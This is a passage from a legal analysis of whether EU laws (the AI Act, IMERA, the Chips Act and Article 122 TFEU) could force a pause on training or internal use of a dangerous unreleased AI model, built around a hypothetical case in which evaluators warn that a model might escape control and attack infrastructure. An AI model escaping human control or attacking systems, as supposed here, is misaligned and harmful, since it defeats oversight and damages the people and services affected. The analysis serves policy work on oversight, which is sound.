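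Kwon and Casper treat this uncertainty as a defect in the law, listing unclear scope among the gaps that can let internal models escape oversight. Article 92 lets the AI Office discuss a provider's internal testing and safeguards before requesting access to a model, so the Office can already ask about some of the matters that Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose. But it can be sure it has this power only for models that the Act covers.

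The broad reading is convincing for a new version of a model already on sale, and fairly strong for a model that staff in the EU use to build or run commercial products. The narrow reading is stronger for a model that has its own pre-training run and that a company uses only to develop the next model and does not plan to sell. The binding articles tie the duties on models to the market, and the main text supporting the broad reading is a recital.

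### Inspections of AI systems

The Commission could also use its new powers over AI systems to reach internal use. Employees usually work with a model through a system that adds an interface and tools, and the Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU. Since July 2026, the AI Office has been the sole supervisor of most systems that a provider builds on its own model.

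For these systems, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy data, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. If the company resists, national authorities must help the AI Office, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge to authorise the entry, the judge may check only that the proposed force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover. The new articles use "order", which makes the use of "request" in Article 93 look more significant.

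In the test case, inspectors could therefore enter the Paris office unless the exclusion for scientific research applied. A halt would be much harder to obtain. The remedies borrowed from the market surveillance regulation include making a product inoperable, but the AI Office would normally have to show that the system broke a rule, and few rules apply to an internal coding agent. The Act's strict duties for high-risk systems begin only in December 2027, and research engineering is not on its list of high-risk uses. The company could also cut off its Paris staff from the system, which would leave the AI Office with no use in the EU to supervise.

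### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's first contacts with developers under the new regime were informal. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported in August that the Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's cyber incidents. Before it had the power to compel access, the Commission had spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company agreed in June. In an emergency like the test case, a delay that long would last longer than the halt.

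The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives some idea of how quickly it might act under the AI Act. The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph warns that the AI Office has fewer resources for its task. The unit responsible for models with systemic risk is small, and a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

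A request to withdraw an American company's leading model would probably also lead the United States to threaten retaliation. President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a competition law for digital markets.

### The test case

The AI Act applies more easily to the developer's older models because they are on sale in the EU. The Commission can request documents, evaluate the models and request their restriction or withdrawal, even though the company is American. If a model dates from before August 2025, most of the developer's duties for it are not yet enforceable. Otherwise, the main question is whether a withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate".

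That is doubtful, because the evaluators have warned about the next version and found nothing wrong with the older ones. If the Commission took safe products off the market to force a pause in research, the company could allege a misuse of powers, which is a ground for annulment in EU law. Europe's market leverage is therefore legally weaker than it first appears. The Commission would have a much stronger case if an evaluation found the same dangerous tendencies in the older models.

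What the Commission can do about the unreleased model depends much on how the company made it. If it comes from the same pre-training run as a model on sale, the Commission regards the two as the same model, and the AI Office can demand the access that employees have. If the AI Office's evaluation raised serious concern, the Commission could request a pause in training and internal use as a mitigation measure. The company would object that a halt to research is a different kind of measure from those Article 93 names, and would probably invoke its right to scientific freedom.

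The evaluation would take part of the time available. Wijk and colleagues needed six days to study a single incident. The AI Office would first have to consult the Board and obtain access, and the company would normally have ten working days to respond to the proposed measure. If everyone hurried, the request might arrive within several weeks. A company that refused could be fined, but only after at least another 21 days, and the fine would not stop the training.

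If the model comes from a new pre-training run, the Commission would have to rely on the argument from Recital 97. That argument is stronger because the Paris researchers use the model in their daily work, and it would be stronger still if the model's code went into products on sale. The Commission could then allege that the company had failed to mitigate a risk arising from development, treat that as a *prima facie* infringement and order a halt as an interim measure. This is the fastest way to obtain a halt order under the AI Act and could take only days. It would succeed only if a court accepted that the Act covers the unreleased model, that the Commission may order interim measures at all, and that such a measure can stop research as well as a sale.

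## EU supply-crisis laws: the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act and the Chips Act

The AI Act's powers over an unreleased model depend on whether it counts as being on the market. That question does not arise under two other EU laws, which deal with supply crises rather than AI: the *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (IMERA) of 2024 and the Chips Act of 2023, which covers semiconductors. Under each law, the Council can declare an emergency, and the Commission can then make requests of companies or, for some chip factories, give orders. Neither law includes a power to stop an activity, so a halt could only be a side effect of another measure.

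### The three stages of IMERA

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, member states restricted travel and the supply of scarce goods without coordinating. The Commission lost several weeks, partly because it did not know which national authorities to contact. The EU wrote IMERA to prevent a repeat, and the Act has applied since 29 May 2026. It is meant to keep goods, services and people moving through the internal market and to keep essential supplies available.

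IMERA defines a crisis as an "exceptional, unexpected and sudden" event of extraordinary scale, whether natural or man-made. The event must also disrupt free movement or supply chains and have, or be capable of having, a severe effect on the internal market. The recitals give forest fires, earthquakes and large-scale cyber attacks as examples. A cyber attack by an escaped AI model could therefore be a crisis, but a laboratory accident with no effect on trade could not.

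Contingency planning is continuous. The Commission trains national officials, runs stress tests at least every two years and helps companies draw up voluntary crisis protocols. Each member state has a liaison office that must alert the Commission and the other states to any incident that significantly disrupts the market or could do so. A board of national representatives, chaired by the Commission, gives advice at every stage.

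The *vigilance mode* covers the threat of a crisis that could become an internal market emergency within six months. The Commission proposes it and the Council activates it, for up to six months at a time. The Council also lists the goods and services whose supply is at risk. National authorities then monitor those supplies and may question the companies involved, which do not have to answer.

The *emergency mode* is for a crisis that is already causing severe disruption. The Council again acts on a proposal from the Commission, and it can activate this mode for up to six months at a time without first activating the vigilance mode. Both institutions must have "concrete and reliable evidence" of obstacles to free movement that affect at least one vital sector. The Council has no deadline for its decision, so it could act within days or not at all. The European Parliament has no vote, but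 it receives notice of the decision and can question the Commission in committee.

### Requests that companies can refuse

Activating the emergency mode gives the Commission power over companies only if the Council also adopts a list of crisis-relevant goods or services. These are goods or services that are essential for responding to the crisis and that vital parts of society or the economy cannot do without. The Commission can then take measures only for items on the list.

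The first measure is a request for information, which starts as a voluntary invitation to companies. The Commission can send it only if there is a severe shortage or an imminent threat of one. If a company doesn't answer or its answer is inadequate, the Commission can address a formal decision to it, and the company then has up to 20 working days to supply the information or explain why it cannot. A company may refuse if answering could significantly disrupt its operations, and the Act sets no fine for refusing. The Commission can ask only about production capacity, stocks, expected output for the next three months and disruptions to supply.

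The second measure is a *priority-rated request*, in which the Commission asks a company to produce or supply certain goods ahead of its other work. The Commission can make one only during a severe and persistent shortage that no other measure in the Act could relieve, and must state in the request that the company is free to refuse. If the company accepts, the request becomes binding and takes precedence over the company's other contracts for those goods. The company receives a fair price, and customers whose deliveries are late as a result cannot claim damages under member-state law.

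A company can be fined only if it accepts a request and then fails to carry it out, deliberately or through gross negligence. The maximum fine is €100,000, or €25,000 for a small or medium-sized business. As under the AI Act, the company has at least 21 days to reply before it is fined and can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice.

The Act does not apply to semiconductors, electricity and other energy products, financial services or defence products. Most of it also excludes medicines and medical devices, although its rules on free movement still cover them. The Commission therefore cannot use IMERA to put pressure on a training cluster by redirecting its chips or electricity. Like the EU treaty, the Act leaves national security to the member states.

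### How the proposal became weaker

The Commission's proposal of September 2022 was tougher on companies than the final Act. It provided for priority-rated orders, and a company that refused one had to give serious reasons. The final Act replaced these orders with requests, which a company can refuse without giving a reason.

Parliament and the Council also narrowed the definition of a crisis by requiring that the event disrupt free movement or supply chains. In the proposal, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)459*, an event only had to be exceptional, unexpected, sudden and extraordinary in scale. Under that wording, a sudden AI emergency might have counted as a crisis before it affected any trade, but this would not have produced a halt order, because the proposal's vigilance mode already concerned the supply of important goods and services.

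The Act constrains member states more than companies. Moberg's *Internal Market Emergency* analyses the emergency mode as a shift in the balance of power that gives emergency powers to the Council and the Commission and narrows the treaty exceptions available to member states in an emergency. The text of the Act supports the point about member states more strongly, because its limits on national governments are binding, while the Commission's new powers over companies rest largely on consent.

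### The national measures that IMERA forbids

During the emergency mode, a member state responding to the emergency may not introduce:

- measures with no time limit
- bans on exporting crisis-relevant goods or services to other member states, or on moving such goods through its territory
- other restrictions on exports or cross-border services within the EU, if they disrupt the supply of crisis-relevant items or make a shortage worse
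- measures that discriminate by nationality or, for companies, by the location of their registered office, central administration or main place of business
- measures that stop people from returning to their home country
- certain travel bans, including bans on business travel for research and development of crisis-relevant goods.

A government that restricts trade can normally defend the restriction under a treaty exception, such as public security. IMERA's recitals rule out that defence for the measures on this list by treating these measures as disproportionate in every case. IMERA is meant to help Europe through emergencies, but it could in principle obstruct a national halt order.

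Suppose an AI model has carried out a large cyber attack, the Council has activated the emergency mode, and cloud computing is on the list of crisis-relevant services. The country that hosts the developer's training cluster then orders a 60-day halt. The order meets two legal requirements, because it has a time limit and it targets the company because its model is dangerous, not because of where its head office is.

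The rule on cross-border services is more of a problem. If the government shut down the whole data centre, hospitals in neighbouring countries might lose computing services they needed, and the order would worsen the shortage, which IMERA forbids. Stopping only the training run would instead free computing capacity for other customers and could even relieve the shortage. A government in this position should therefore limit its order to the training run.

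IMERA also requires governments to tell those affected about a restriction on free movement before it enters into force. If a halt order counted as such a restriction, the company would learn of it in advance and could copy the model weights to another country. The Act sets no minimum notice, so a government could give very little warning.

These limits apply only while the emergency mode is active, and only to measures that respond to that emergency. A halt order based on the evaluators' warning would not breach them if it were issued during an unrelated emergency, such as one over floods. In the test case, no disruption has occurred yet, so the emergency mode is not active and a national government is subject to the ordinary rules on free movement. It could also rely on the national security clause, although the Act does not specify how that clause relates to the list of forbidden measures.

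### The Chips Act's crisis stage

IMERA excludes semiconductors because the Chips Act had already given them their own crisis procedure. Most of the Chips Act is about building up the European chip industry, but its crisis chapter lets the Commission give a company a binding order, which IMERA does not.

The Chips Act sets two conditions for a semiconductor crisis. First, serious disruptions to the supply chain, or serious obstacles to trade in chips within the EU, must cause significant shortages of chips or the materials for making them. Second, those shortages must prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products to the point of seriously harming critical sectors. The Act lists 13 of these sectors, including energy, health, banking, defence and digital infrastructure.

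If the Commission finds reliable evidence of such a crisis, it consults a board of national representatives and may propose that the Council activate the *crisis stage*. The Council decides by qualified majority, which normally means 55 percent of the member states representing 65 percent of the EU's population, so no single government has a veto. The crisis stage can last up to 12 months, and the Council can extend it. Three measures are available during this stage.

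1. *Information gathering.* The Commission can ask companies in the semiconductor supply chain about their production capabilities, capacities and current disruptions. A company that deliberately gives false information, or fails to answer without good reason, risks a fine of up to €300,000.

2. *Priority-rated orders.* The Commission can require certain factories to accept an order for chips and to fill it before their other work. The customer must belong to a critical sector or supply one, and must have tried to manage the shortage by other means. The order is a last resort. The Commission must hear the factory first and cannot go ahead if the factory is unable to make the product or would suffer particular hardship. As under IMERA, the factory receives a fair price and protection from claims by its other customers.

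3. *Common purchasing.* If at least two member states ask, the Commission can buy chips for the public authorities of every member state that wants to take part. It can also finance production in return for a priority right to the result.

A company that disobeys a priority-rated order can be fined up to 1.5 percent of its daily turnover for each working day of non-compliance. For a company with annual sales of €10 billion, that is up to about €410,000 a day. The Commission cannot impose a similar daily fine on a developer that ignores a request under Article 93 of the AI Act to restrict a model.

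However, the Commission can give these orders to only a few companies, mainly those that own one of two kinds of factory, *integrated production facilities* and *open EU foundries*. Both must be the first of their kind in the EU, and an open foundry also makes chips for unrelated companies. A factory has this status only if its owner applied for it, and the status brings benefits such as faster permits. A factory that loses the status early must still follow the orders for the period originally set.

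The Commission can also give orders to semiconductor companies that agreed to this when they took public money. It can also act if a foreign government has told a company in the EU to put certain customers first and this significantly affects critical sectors. During the crisis stage, other chipmakers only have to answer requests for information.

The Council appears never to have activated the crisis stage. *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), the European Commission's proposal to replace the current law, describes a simulation the Commission ran with member states in 2025. It also mentions a real disruption, the Nexperia case, which followed a Dutch government order against the chipmaker. In its evaluation of the current Act, the Commission concluded that the EU still knows too little about chip supply chains to be well prepared for a crisis.

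### What the revision would change

The June 2026 proposal leaves unchanged the two conditions for a crisis, the Council's vote and the 12-month limit. Priority-rated orders would remain but would bind new categories of project, called European semiconductor technology initiatives and strategic projects. Chastanet, a Commission official, told Science|Business that most of the current instruments "remain the same".

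The larger change is that, before a crisis, the Commission could demand information from companies after an alert and an emergency board meeting, without waiting for the Council to activate anything. It could send these requests to any company in the semiconductor value chain that sells products or services in the EU, including a foreign chip designer with no factory there. Companies that joined a new platform for sharing supply data would be exempt. The Commission could also require sectors especially exposed to shortages to stockpile chips or buy from more than one supplier.

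For an AI emergency, the early questions would be the most useful part. If the Commission could show that it needed the information to assess a risk to supply, they could help it find out who was receiving large numbers of AI chips, but not what anyone was doing with them. None of this is available yet because the new law has not been adopted. In a joint declaration of April 2026, Parliament, the Council and the Commission set the second quarter of 2027 as the target for adopting it.

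### Activating either law on the evaluators' warning

IMERA's vigilance mode comes closest to fitting the test case because it requires a threat rather than actual harm. The Commission would have to argue that the next version of the model might escape within six months and then disrupt trade, for example by attacking ports or telephone networks. The second prediction would depend on the first, but the Act allows for some prediction because it calls for the Commission to consider how soon a threat might become an emergency.

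The evaluators' warning might be enough to start the procedure. If the Council agreed, national officials could monitor the supply of listed goods and services and ask companies questions that they could decline to answer, but the procedure would not let anyone enter the laboratory or test the model.

The emergency mode of the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act cannot be activated, because nothing has yet obstructed free movement. The crisis stage of the Chips Act cannot be activated either, because a developer that trains a dangerous model does not cause a shortage of chips in hospitals unless it buys so many that other buyers go without. In that case, the crisis would be the shortage, whether or not the model was dangerous.

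### Listing AI services or compute as crisis-relevant

In an emergency, the Council could probably put some AI services on IMERA's list. IMERA does not exclude digital services, so a cloud service or a widely used AI model could qualify if vital services depended on it and it was essential to the response. It is less clear whether hardware could qualify. IMERA excludes semiconductors, defined as materials or components, but a complete server is neither. The Council could argue that servers are separate goods, while a manufacturer would reply that buying AI servers is mainly a way of buying the chips inside them.

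The unreleased model itself would be hard to list because nobody outside the company uses it, so society can hardly depend on it. It might qualify if the authorities needed it to repair damage from an attack.

Listing compute would also do little to control it. Priority-rated requests cover goods but not services, so the Commission could not ask a data centre to put certain customers first. Its questions about a service could cover only disruptions and shortages. The Commission could buy computing time for member states, but only from a willing seller.

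If the Council added computing to the list, the clearest legal effect would be to protect the service. Member states could no longer ban its supply to other EU countries while responding to the emergency, which would make it harder for a national government to shut down a data centre.

### Starving the training cluster of chips

A more indirect plan would use the Chips Act to send scarce chips to hospitals and power grids, leaving fewer for the developer. It fails first because of timing. The cluster in the test case already has its chips, and a priority-rated order applies to what a factory will make next, so the Commission cannot use one to remove installed chips. A lack of new deliveries might slow an expansion of the cluster, but it would barely affect a training run over 60 days.

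Another obstacle is that the European Commission can give priority-rated orders only to companies in the EU, so it cannot redirect AI chips from a factory in Taiwan. According to the Commission, the EU makes less than a tenth of the world's semiconductors. The EU relies on American and Asian suppliers for nearly all of the most advanced kinds, including AI chips. Chastanet said data centres need processors, AI accelerators and memory, "exactly the three categories of semiconductors that we don't have in Europe". The proposed revision gives the highest priority to a European factory for advanced chips, but pilot production there might begin only between 2030 and 2033.

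Europe does make many power chips, which control the flow of electricity, and data centres need those too. An order that sent these chips to power grids might delay spare parts for data centres or the construction of a new one. But digital infrastructure is also one of the Act's critical sectors, which under EU law includes cloud companies and data centres. The operator of the training cluster could therefore ask for priority and might be supplied before other buyers.

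The Commission may use these measures only as far as a shortage requires. If it used a real shortage as a pretext for slowing an AI company, the company could allege a misuse of powers.

### Why supply laws cannot easily stop an activity

A supply law can stop an activity only by giving other work priority over it. When the Commission makes a factory produce chips for hospitals first, the factory has to put other work aside. A similar order for compute could halt a training run if it required the data centre to serve hospitals first and the hospitals needed every chip in it.

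No EU supply-crisis law allows such an order. Even if one did, the halt could last only while the hospitals were short of computing, even if the danger continued. The developer could also move the run to another data centre, since the order would cover the first data centre's capacity rather than the model.

Both laws also rest on the assumption that more production is better. During an emergency, IMERA lets the Commission speed up the approval of scarce products and lets national authorities authorise some of them before the usual checks are complete, provided the products are safe. Officials worried about a dangerous model would instead want a way to add checks and delay.

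These powers would be more useful after an escape. If a model had damaged computer systems across Europe, the Council could activate the emergency mode and list replacement equipment and repair services. Member states could not then stop repair crews from crossing their borders, and the Commission could buy equipment on behalf of several governments at once. If the attack had also caused a serious chip shortage, some European factories could be required under the Chips Act to fill orders for hospitals and power companies first.

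## Article 122 TFEU: emergency measures by the Council

Article 122 TFEU lets the Council write new rules during an emergency, whereas IMERA and the Chips Act give the Commission only the powers that Parliament and the Council wrote into them in advance. The Council has used the article to tax oil companies, cap the revenue of power stations and keep the assets of Russia's central bank frozen. It adopted the Russian measure nine days after the Commission proposed it. This makes Article 122 the EU's quickest way to create a power that the AI Act may lack, such as a power to stop research on an unreleased model. But a treaty article about the economy may not support such an order.

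### Two paragraphs and a majority vote

Article 122 gives the Council two separate powers, of which only the first could support an order to a company. Under paragraph 1, in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, the Council may decide "upon the measures appropriate to the economic situation", in a spirit of solidarity between member states. The paragraph gives the example of severe difficulties in the supply of certain products, notably energy. Under paragraph 2, the Council may grant EU financial assistance to a member state that is in difficulty, or under serious threat of it, because of a natural disaster or an exceptional event beyond its control.

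In both cases the Commission makes a proposal and the Council decides by qualified majority. Blocking a measure takes at least four governments representing more than 35 percent of the EU's population, so France alone could not protect Mistral from a training ban.

The European Parliament has no vote on Article 122 measures. The Council's president informs Parliament of financial assistance under paragraph 2 after the decision, while paragraph 1 does not require Parliament to be informed at all (Mańko, 2025, *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU*). Parliament has tried to gain some influence through its own rules of procedure. Since July 2024, Rule 138 has provided for its President to invite the Commission to explain why it chose Article 122, and for its legal affairs committee to check the choice. Parliament can sue if it disagrees with the choice, but a court will not annul a measure merely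 because the Commission ignored the invitation.

A joint declaration of 2020 also allows Parliament and the Council to spend up to two months examining a proposal's effects on the EU budget, but only if those effects are appreciable. A ban on training would cost the budget little, so the declaration should not delay one.

Unlike an implementing act, a regulation under Article 122 is based directly on the treaty, not on another EU law. Mańko concludes that the courts cannot review such a regulation for conformity with ordinary EU legislation, because the two have the same rank. The AI Act's exclusion for research would therefore not, by itself, stop the Council from temporarily regulating research.

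### What the Council has done to private firms

The 1957 Treaty of Rome contained an earlier version of this power, which required unanimity. The Council had adopted 137 acts under it by 2010, on subjects that included farming, fisheries and energy. The measures since 2020 are fewer but much larger.

| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | Days | Effect on private firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURE employment loans | 2 April 2020 | 19 May 2020 | 47 | No duties; loans to governments |
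| Gas saving target | 20 July 2022 | 5 August 2022 | 16 | No direct duties; a target for governments |
| Electricity revenue cap and fossil-fuel profits levy | 14 September 2022 | 6 October 2022 | 22 | Payments to governments |
| Faster permits for renewable energy | 9 November 2022 | 22 December 2022 | 43 | A benefit to developers |
| Gas price limit | 22 November 2022 | 22 December 2022 | 30 | A conditional ban on some trades |
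| SAFE defence loans | 19 March 2025 | 27 May 2025 | 69 | No general duties; loans to governments |
| Immobilised Russian assets | 3 December 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 9 | A ban on transfers |

The largest sums went to governments. SURE offered member states up to €100 billion in loans to help keep people in work during the pandemic. SAFE, which the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)* describes as voluntary, offers up to €150 billion for defence investment. Neither scheme is much of a precedent for imposing an order on an unwilling company.

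Two of the 2022 energy measures also worked mainly through governments. Marin describes the gas target as a 15 percent cut in each member state's demand between August 2022 and March 2023. Governments chose how to achieve it. The permit regulation benefited companies by simplifying the procedures for building renewable energy projects.

The October 2022 regulation was much harder on companies. It capped what many electricity producers could earn at €180 per megawatt-hour and took all the revenue above that. It also introduced a "solidarity contribution", a levy on the profits of oil, gas, coal and refinery companies in 2022 and 2023. The levy took at least 33 percent of the part of a company's profit that was more than 20 percent above its average for the previous four years, according to The Irish Times' *Corrib Gas operator’s challenge to windfall energy tax referred to EU court* (2024).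 A company that normally made €100 million and then made €200 million would pay at least €26.4 million, which is 33 percent of the €80 million above the threshold.

*The uncertainty regarding the price cap levy of regulation 2022* (Vovk, 2026) reports that the regulation entered into force two days after the Council adopted it. Agence Europe's *Energy price crisis revenue collected from mandatory solidarity contribution* reports a Commission estimate that the levy would raise €28.661 billion. The Council can therefore use Article 122 to impose heavy costs on private companies, although companies that paid this levy could continue pumping oil.

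Only the gas price limit and the Russian assets regulation imposed bans. Under the gas price limit, exchanges could not accept orders for certain gas contracts above a moving ceiling once prices had stayed over €180 per megawatt-hour, and well above world prices, for three working days. Prices never met those conditions while the limit was in force. The Council wrote this ban in advance and tied it to a measurable event. It could write a pause on AI training in the same way, to begin when an official evaluation finds a specified danger.

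The Russian assets regulation is closer to a halt order. It forbids transfers of the Russian central bank's immobilised assets, worth about €210 billion, back to that bank. Euroclear, a private financial company in Belgium, holds much of the money. Before the regulation, the assets were frozen under sanctions that the member states had to renew unanimously every six months, so one government could have ended the freeze by blocking renewal. The Council used Article 122 to replace that arrangement with a majority decision. But the ban preserved a freeze that was already nearly four years old, and it did not require anyone to stop work in progress.

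Another levy was under discussion in 2026, after fuel prices rose sharply again. In April, the EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, told Parliament that the Commission was assessing a more coordinated approach to windfall taxes (Faggionato, 2026, *Brussels backs windfall tax on big firms to ease energy crisis pain*). In November, a legal study suggested that the EU could avoid needing unanimity by designing a levy around climate or energy aims (Euronews, 2026, *EU windfall tax on fossil fuel profits legally feasible, study finds*). The 2022 levy had passed by majority under Article 122, and companies were still challenging it in court.

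### What the courts have decided

In 1972 the Court of Justice held that the Treaty of Rome's version of the power gave the Council wide discretion. A year later it held that measures taken under that power should be temporary and that the Council should then move to another appropriate legal basis. Lawyers still disagree about how far these rulings apply to Article 122, which is worded differently.

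*Pringle* (2012) and *Anagnostakis* (2017) arose from the euro debt crisis. In *Pringle*, an Irish member of parliament challenged the treaty that set up the eurozone's rescue fund. In *Anagnostakis*, a Greek citizen wanted the Commission to register a petition for a rule letting a state in severe need refuse to repay its debts. Mańko cites both for the point that paragraph 1 cannot support financial assistance to member states, which belongs under paragraph 2. *Pringle* also confirmed that paragraph 2 can be used for one-off assistance. Neither case concerned an order to a private company, so they do not settle whether the Council could halt AI research.

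Germany's Constitutional Court considered Article 122 in a 2022 case about Next Generation EU, the pandemic recovery fund, without first asking the Court of Justice for a ruling. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Impact of the Bundesverfassungsgericht NextGenerationEU’s Judgment on Emergency Energy Regulations* interprets the German court's reasoning as favourable to the energy regulations, since they were temporary and responded to the kind of shortage that Article 122 names. It also warns that the Court of Justice could decide differently, and notes that ExxonMobil had challenged the October 2022 regulation.

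Other companies challenged the profits levy in Belgium, Ireland and Italy, and courts in all three countries referred questions to the Court of Justice. Belgium's Constitutional Court asked whether the levy was valid under Article 122(1), according to Infor.pl (2024). The objection was that a tax is not an emergency economic measure. *EU Excess Profits Tax Ultra Vires?* describes a widespread debate about whether the EU can use Article 122 for taxation.

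On 22 October 2026, Athanasios Rantos, an Advocate General (an independent legal adviser to the Court), sided with the Council. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General Rantos* (2026) summarises his reasons. He considered the levy an urgent, temporary and proportionate economic measure that eased the energy crisis through a coordinated effort by member states. He also accepted the limits on the companies' property and freedom to do business, partly because the levy applied only to exceptional revenues. His Opinion does not bind the judges, who were then beginning their deliberations.

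A separate case, also from Belgium, concerns the revenue cap. In July, Rantos (2026), in *Case C-467-24*, addressed questions including whether taking 100 percent of the surplus respects the right to property. These questions are mostly about the cap's design and fundamental rights, so a ruling on them may add little on the reach of Article 122.

Parliament's challenge to SAFE could matter more. Agence Europe's *European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs considers use of Article 122 inappropriate* reports that the committee unanimously found Article 122 to be the wrong legal basis. Parliament sued in August 2025. According to Council of the EU's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025), Parliament argues that SAFE is industrial policy for defence companies, which belongs under Article 173 TFEU, and that the Council did not adequately explain its choice of legal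 basis. The Council had until 7 November 2025 to file its defence. In April 2026, Finabel (2026) still treated the case as an open test of Article 122's limits. An article in PubAffairs Bruxelles predicts that the Court will uphold SAFE.

Parliament wants the Court to keep the regulation's effects, including the loans, even if the legal basis was wrong, and Andrius Kubilius, the defence commissioner, has spoken of keeping them until a new law can replace the regulation, according to Eunews. The dispute is about who decides in an emergency, so Parliament might well bring a similar case against a pause on AI training even if most of its members supported the pause.

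### Broad and narrow readings

Supporters of a broad reading rely on the open wording of paragraph 1, which does not mention a crisis or an emergency. Merijn Chamon made this point in a 2023 study for the European Parliament. Chamon argues that the Council can adopt a measure that would normally need a different legal basis if the context requires it, and that urgency is only one possible reason. The Council has also used paragraph 1 for permanent frameworks, such as a 2022 regulation on medical supplies that the EU activates during a health emergency.

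Calleja, Rusche and Shipley (2024) argue in *EU Emergency* that such frameworks are acceptable if the powers in them are temporary. Calleja headed the Commission's legal service but was writing in a personal capacity. According to Mańko, they also interpret "economic" broadly to include non-economic measures with significant economic consequences. A halt to AI training would probably qualify under that interpretation.

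The Council's lawyers were more cautious in 2020, when they defended Next Generation EU. They accepted that paragraph 1 covers more than shortages, but said it requires an emergency and a temporary, economic measure. They treated the treaty's example of severe supply difficulties as a guide to how serious the situation must be, and said the Council may not use the article to get around the procedures meant for normal times.

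In a July 2023 resolution on the pandemic, Parliament called on the Commission and the Council to use Article 122 less and to give Parliament more control over emergency measures. The scholars Leino-Sandberg and Ruffert argued in 2022 that basing permanent mechanisms on the article overstretches it. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes SAFE as part of a trend of relying on emergency powers without Parliament that began in the pandemic.

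Practice has favoured the broad reading, and so did the Advocate General in October. But he was dealing with a price shock in energy, the one sector that paragraph 1 names, so nobody had to ask whether the crisis was economic. That question would probably be the main dispute in an AI emergency.

### A six-month pause on large training runs

Suppose the Commission responds to the evaluators' warning by proposing a short Council regulation. For six months, it would forbid anyone in the EU to start or continue a training run above a certain amount of compute, and member states would have to enforce the ban. The assessment of this hypothetical regulation is inferred from the energy and defence precedents, and no court has endorsed it.

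If an order named only one model, the developer could move a large training run to another. An order covering all runs above a compute threshold would prevent this, though the developer could still do many smaller runs. The Council could use the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations or choose a higher one to exempt companies well behind the frontier.

The six-month limit would be the easiest part of the pause to defend, since the October 2022 regulation remained in effect until the end of 2024. The Council could probably renew the pause once if the danger continued. After several renewals, the pause would look like a permanent policy on AI, and a court would ask why Parliament had still not had a vote.

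The Council should also be able to meet the solidarity requirement. According to *Crisis as Legal Catalyst*, the Court of Justice has treated solidarity in energy law as a principle with legal effects, which obliges EU institutions and governments to consider the interests of other member states. An escaped model could damage computer systems in every member state, wherever it was trained, so states that hosted large clusters would bear a cost partly for the others' benefit. The Council could strengthen the case by sharing that cost or by opening the idle chips to hospitals and researchers across the EU. This may be unnecessary, because the Advocate General found the levy's coordinated effort sufficient, although Verfassungsblog (2023) criticised the energy measures as "short on solidarity".

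The link to supply is weaker. Paragraph 1 mentions a shortage only as an example, so the lack of one would not by itself prevent the Council from acting. But the Council's lawyers use that example to measure severity, and in the test case every shop, bank and power station is working normally. The 2022 gas saving target shows that the Council can ask for an activity to be reduced to protect a supply. A training pause would also save electricity, but a court could see that justification as a pretext.

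### Where a court might strike it down

The pause is most open to legal challenge over the words "economic situation". The Council would argue that a model outside human control could disable payments, ports and power grids, and that the pause was meant to protect the economy from that shock. One German commentary partly supports this argument, since it says paragraph 1 covers a situation that is problematic "or risks becoming so". The Russian assets regulation also addressed future harm, but it dealt with a war that had already been damaging the European economy for years, whereas the evaluators are warning about a model that does not exist yet.

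A critic could also argue that the drafters did not intend paragraph 1 to cover threats, because paragraph 2 explicitly covers a state "seriously threatened" with severe difficulties and paragraph 1 has no such words. The Council could reasonably reply that paragraph 1 is deliberately open and gives it wide discretion, but a court might still want more evidence than one group's forecast.

A ruling of 12 November 2026 makes the Council's position somewhat more difficult. Poland had challenged seven EU climate laws, arguing that they were mainly fiscal or affected its energy supply and so needed unanimity. The Court of Justice of the EU dismissed all seven cases (*Treibhausgasemissionen*, 2026). It held that the choice of legal basis depends on objective factors, in particular a measure's aim and content, and not on its likely effects, because assessing them is speculative.

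That ruling was about environmental law, but the same test would apply to a pause. The pause would need an economic aim, and costing developers a lot of money would not be enough to make it economic. This weakens the generous reading in *EU Emergency*. The content of the regulation slightly supports calling it economic, since running a data centre is a business activity. But its real aim would be to stop people from losing control of an AI system, which most people would call public safety.

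The second weakness is that the EU already has a law on the subject. Parliament could say that the Council had used an emergency to reverse a compromise it disliked, the AI Act's exclusion for research. Both institutions kept that exclusion when they amended the Act in July 2026. The Council would have to show that ordinary legislation was too slow. The July amendment would help its case, because it took about eight months from the Commission's proposal. Laprévote, Bellia and Harbor confirm in *Article 122 TFEU as a legal basis for energy emergency measures* that the emergency route is generally much faster.

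Parliament would answer that the danger was not new, since developers had reported serious incidents in the summer of 2026 and the Commission could have proposed a law then. This argument becomes stronger with every month that the EU knows of the gap and does not act. The Council would have a considerably stronger case if the Commission proposed an ordinary law on the same day as the emergency regulation, because the Council could then present the pause as a temporary measure until that law took effect.

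How the Council describes the danger could affect whether it can use Article 122 to pause training. If its reasons concentrate on hostile states, military systems or attacks on governments, the pause may look like a national security measure, which the treaties leave to the member states. If it plays the danger down, the situation may no longer seem severe enough for emergency action. SAFE suggests that security motives do not rule out Article 122, since the Commission justified it by "the current exceptional security context". But SAFE lends money to governments that ask for it, while a training ban could stop a government's own military project. The Council could avoid that conflict by exempting defence work, but this would leave some large training runs outside the pause.

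A pause would also restrict companies more than the levy did. Rantos accepted the levy partly because it took only exceptional profits, while a pause would stop ordinary work by companies that had done nothing wrong. Developers would rely on their Charter rights to property and scientific freedom. They could also point to a milder measure, such as a temporary duty to give the AI Office access to unreleased models. The Council could adopt that measure under Article 122 too. It would be easier to justify as proportionate but would face the same objection that its aim is safety, not economic policy.

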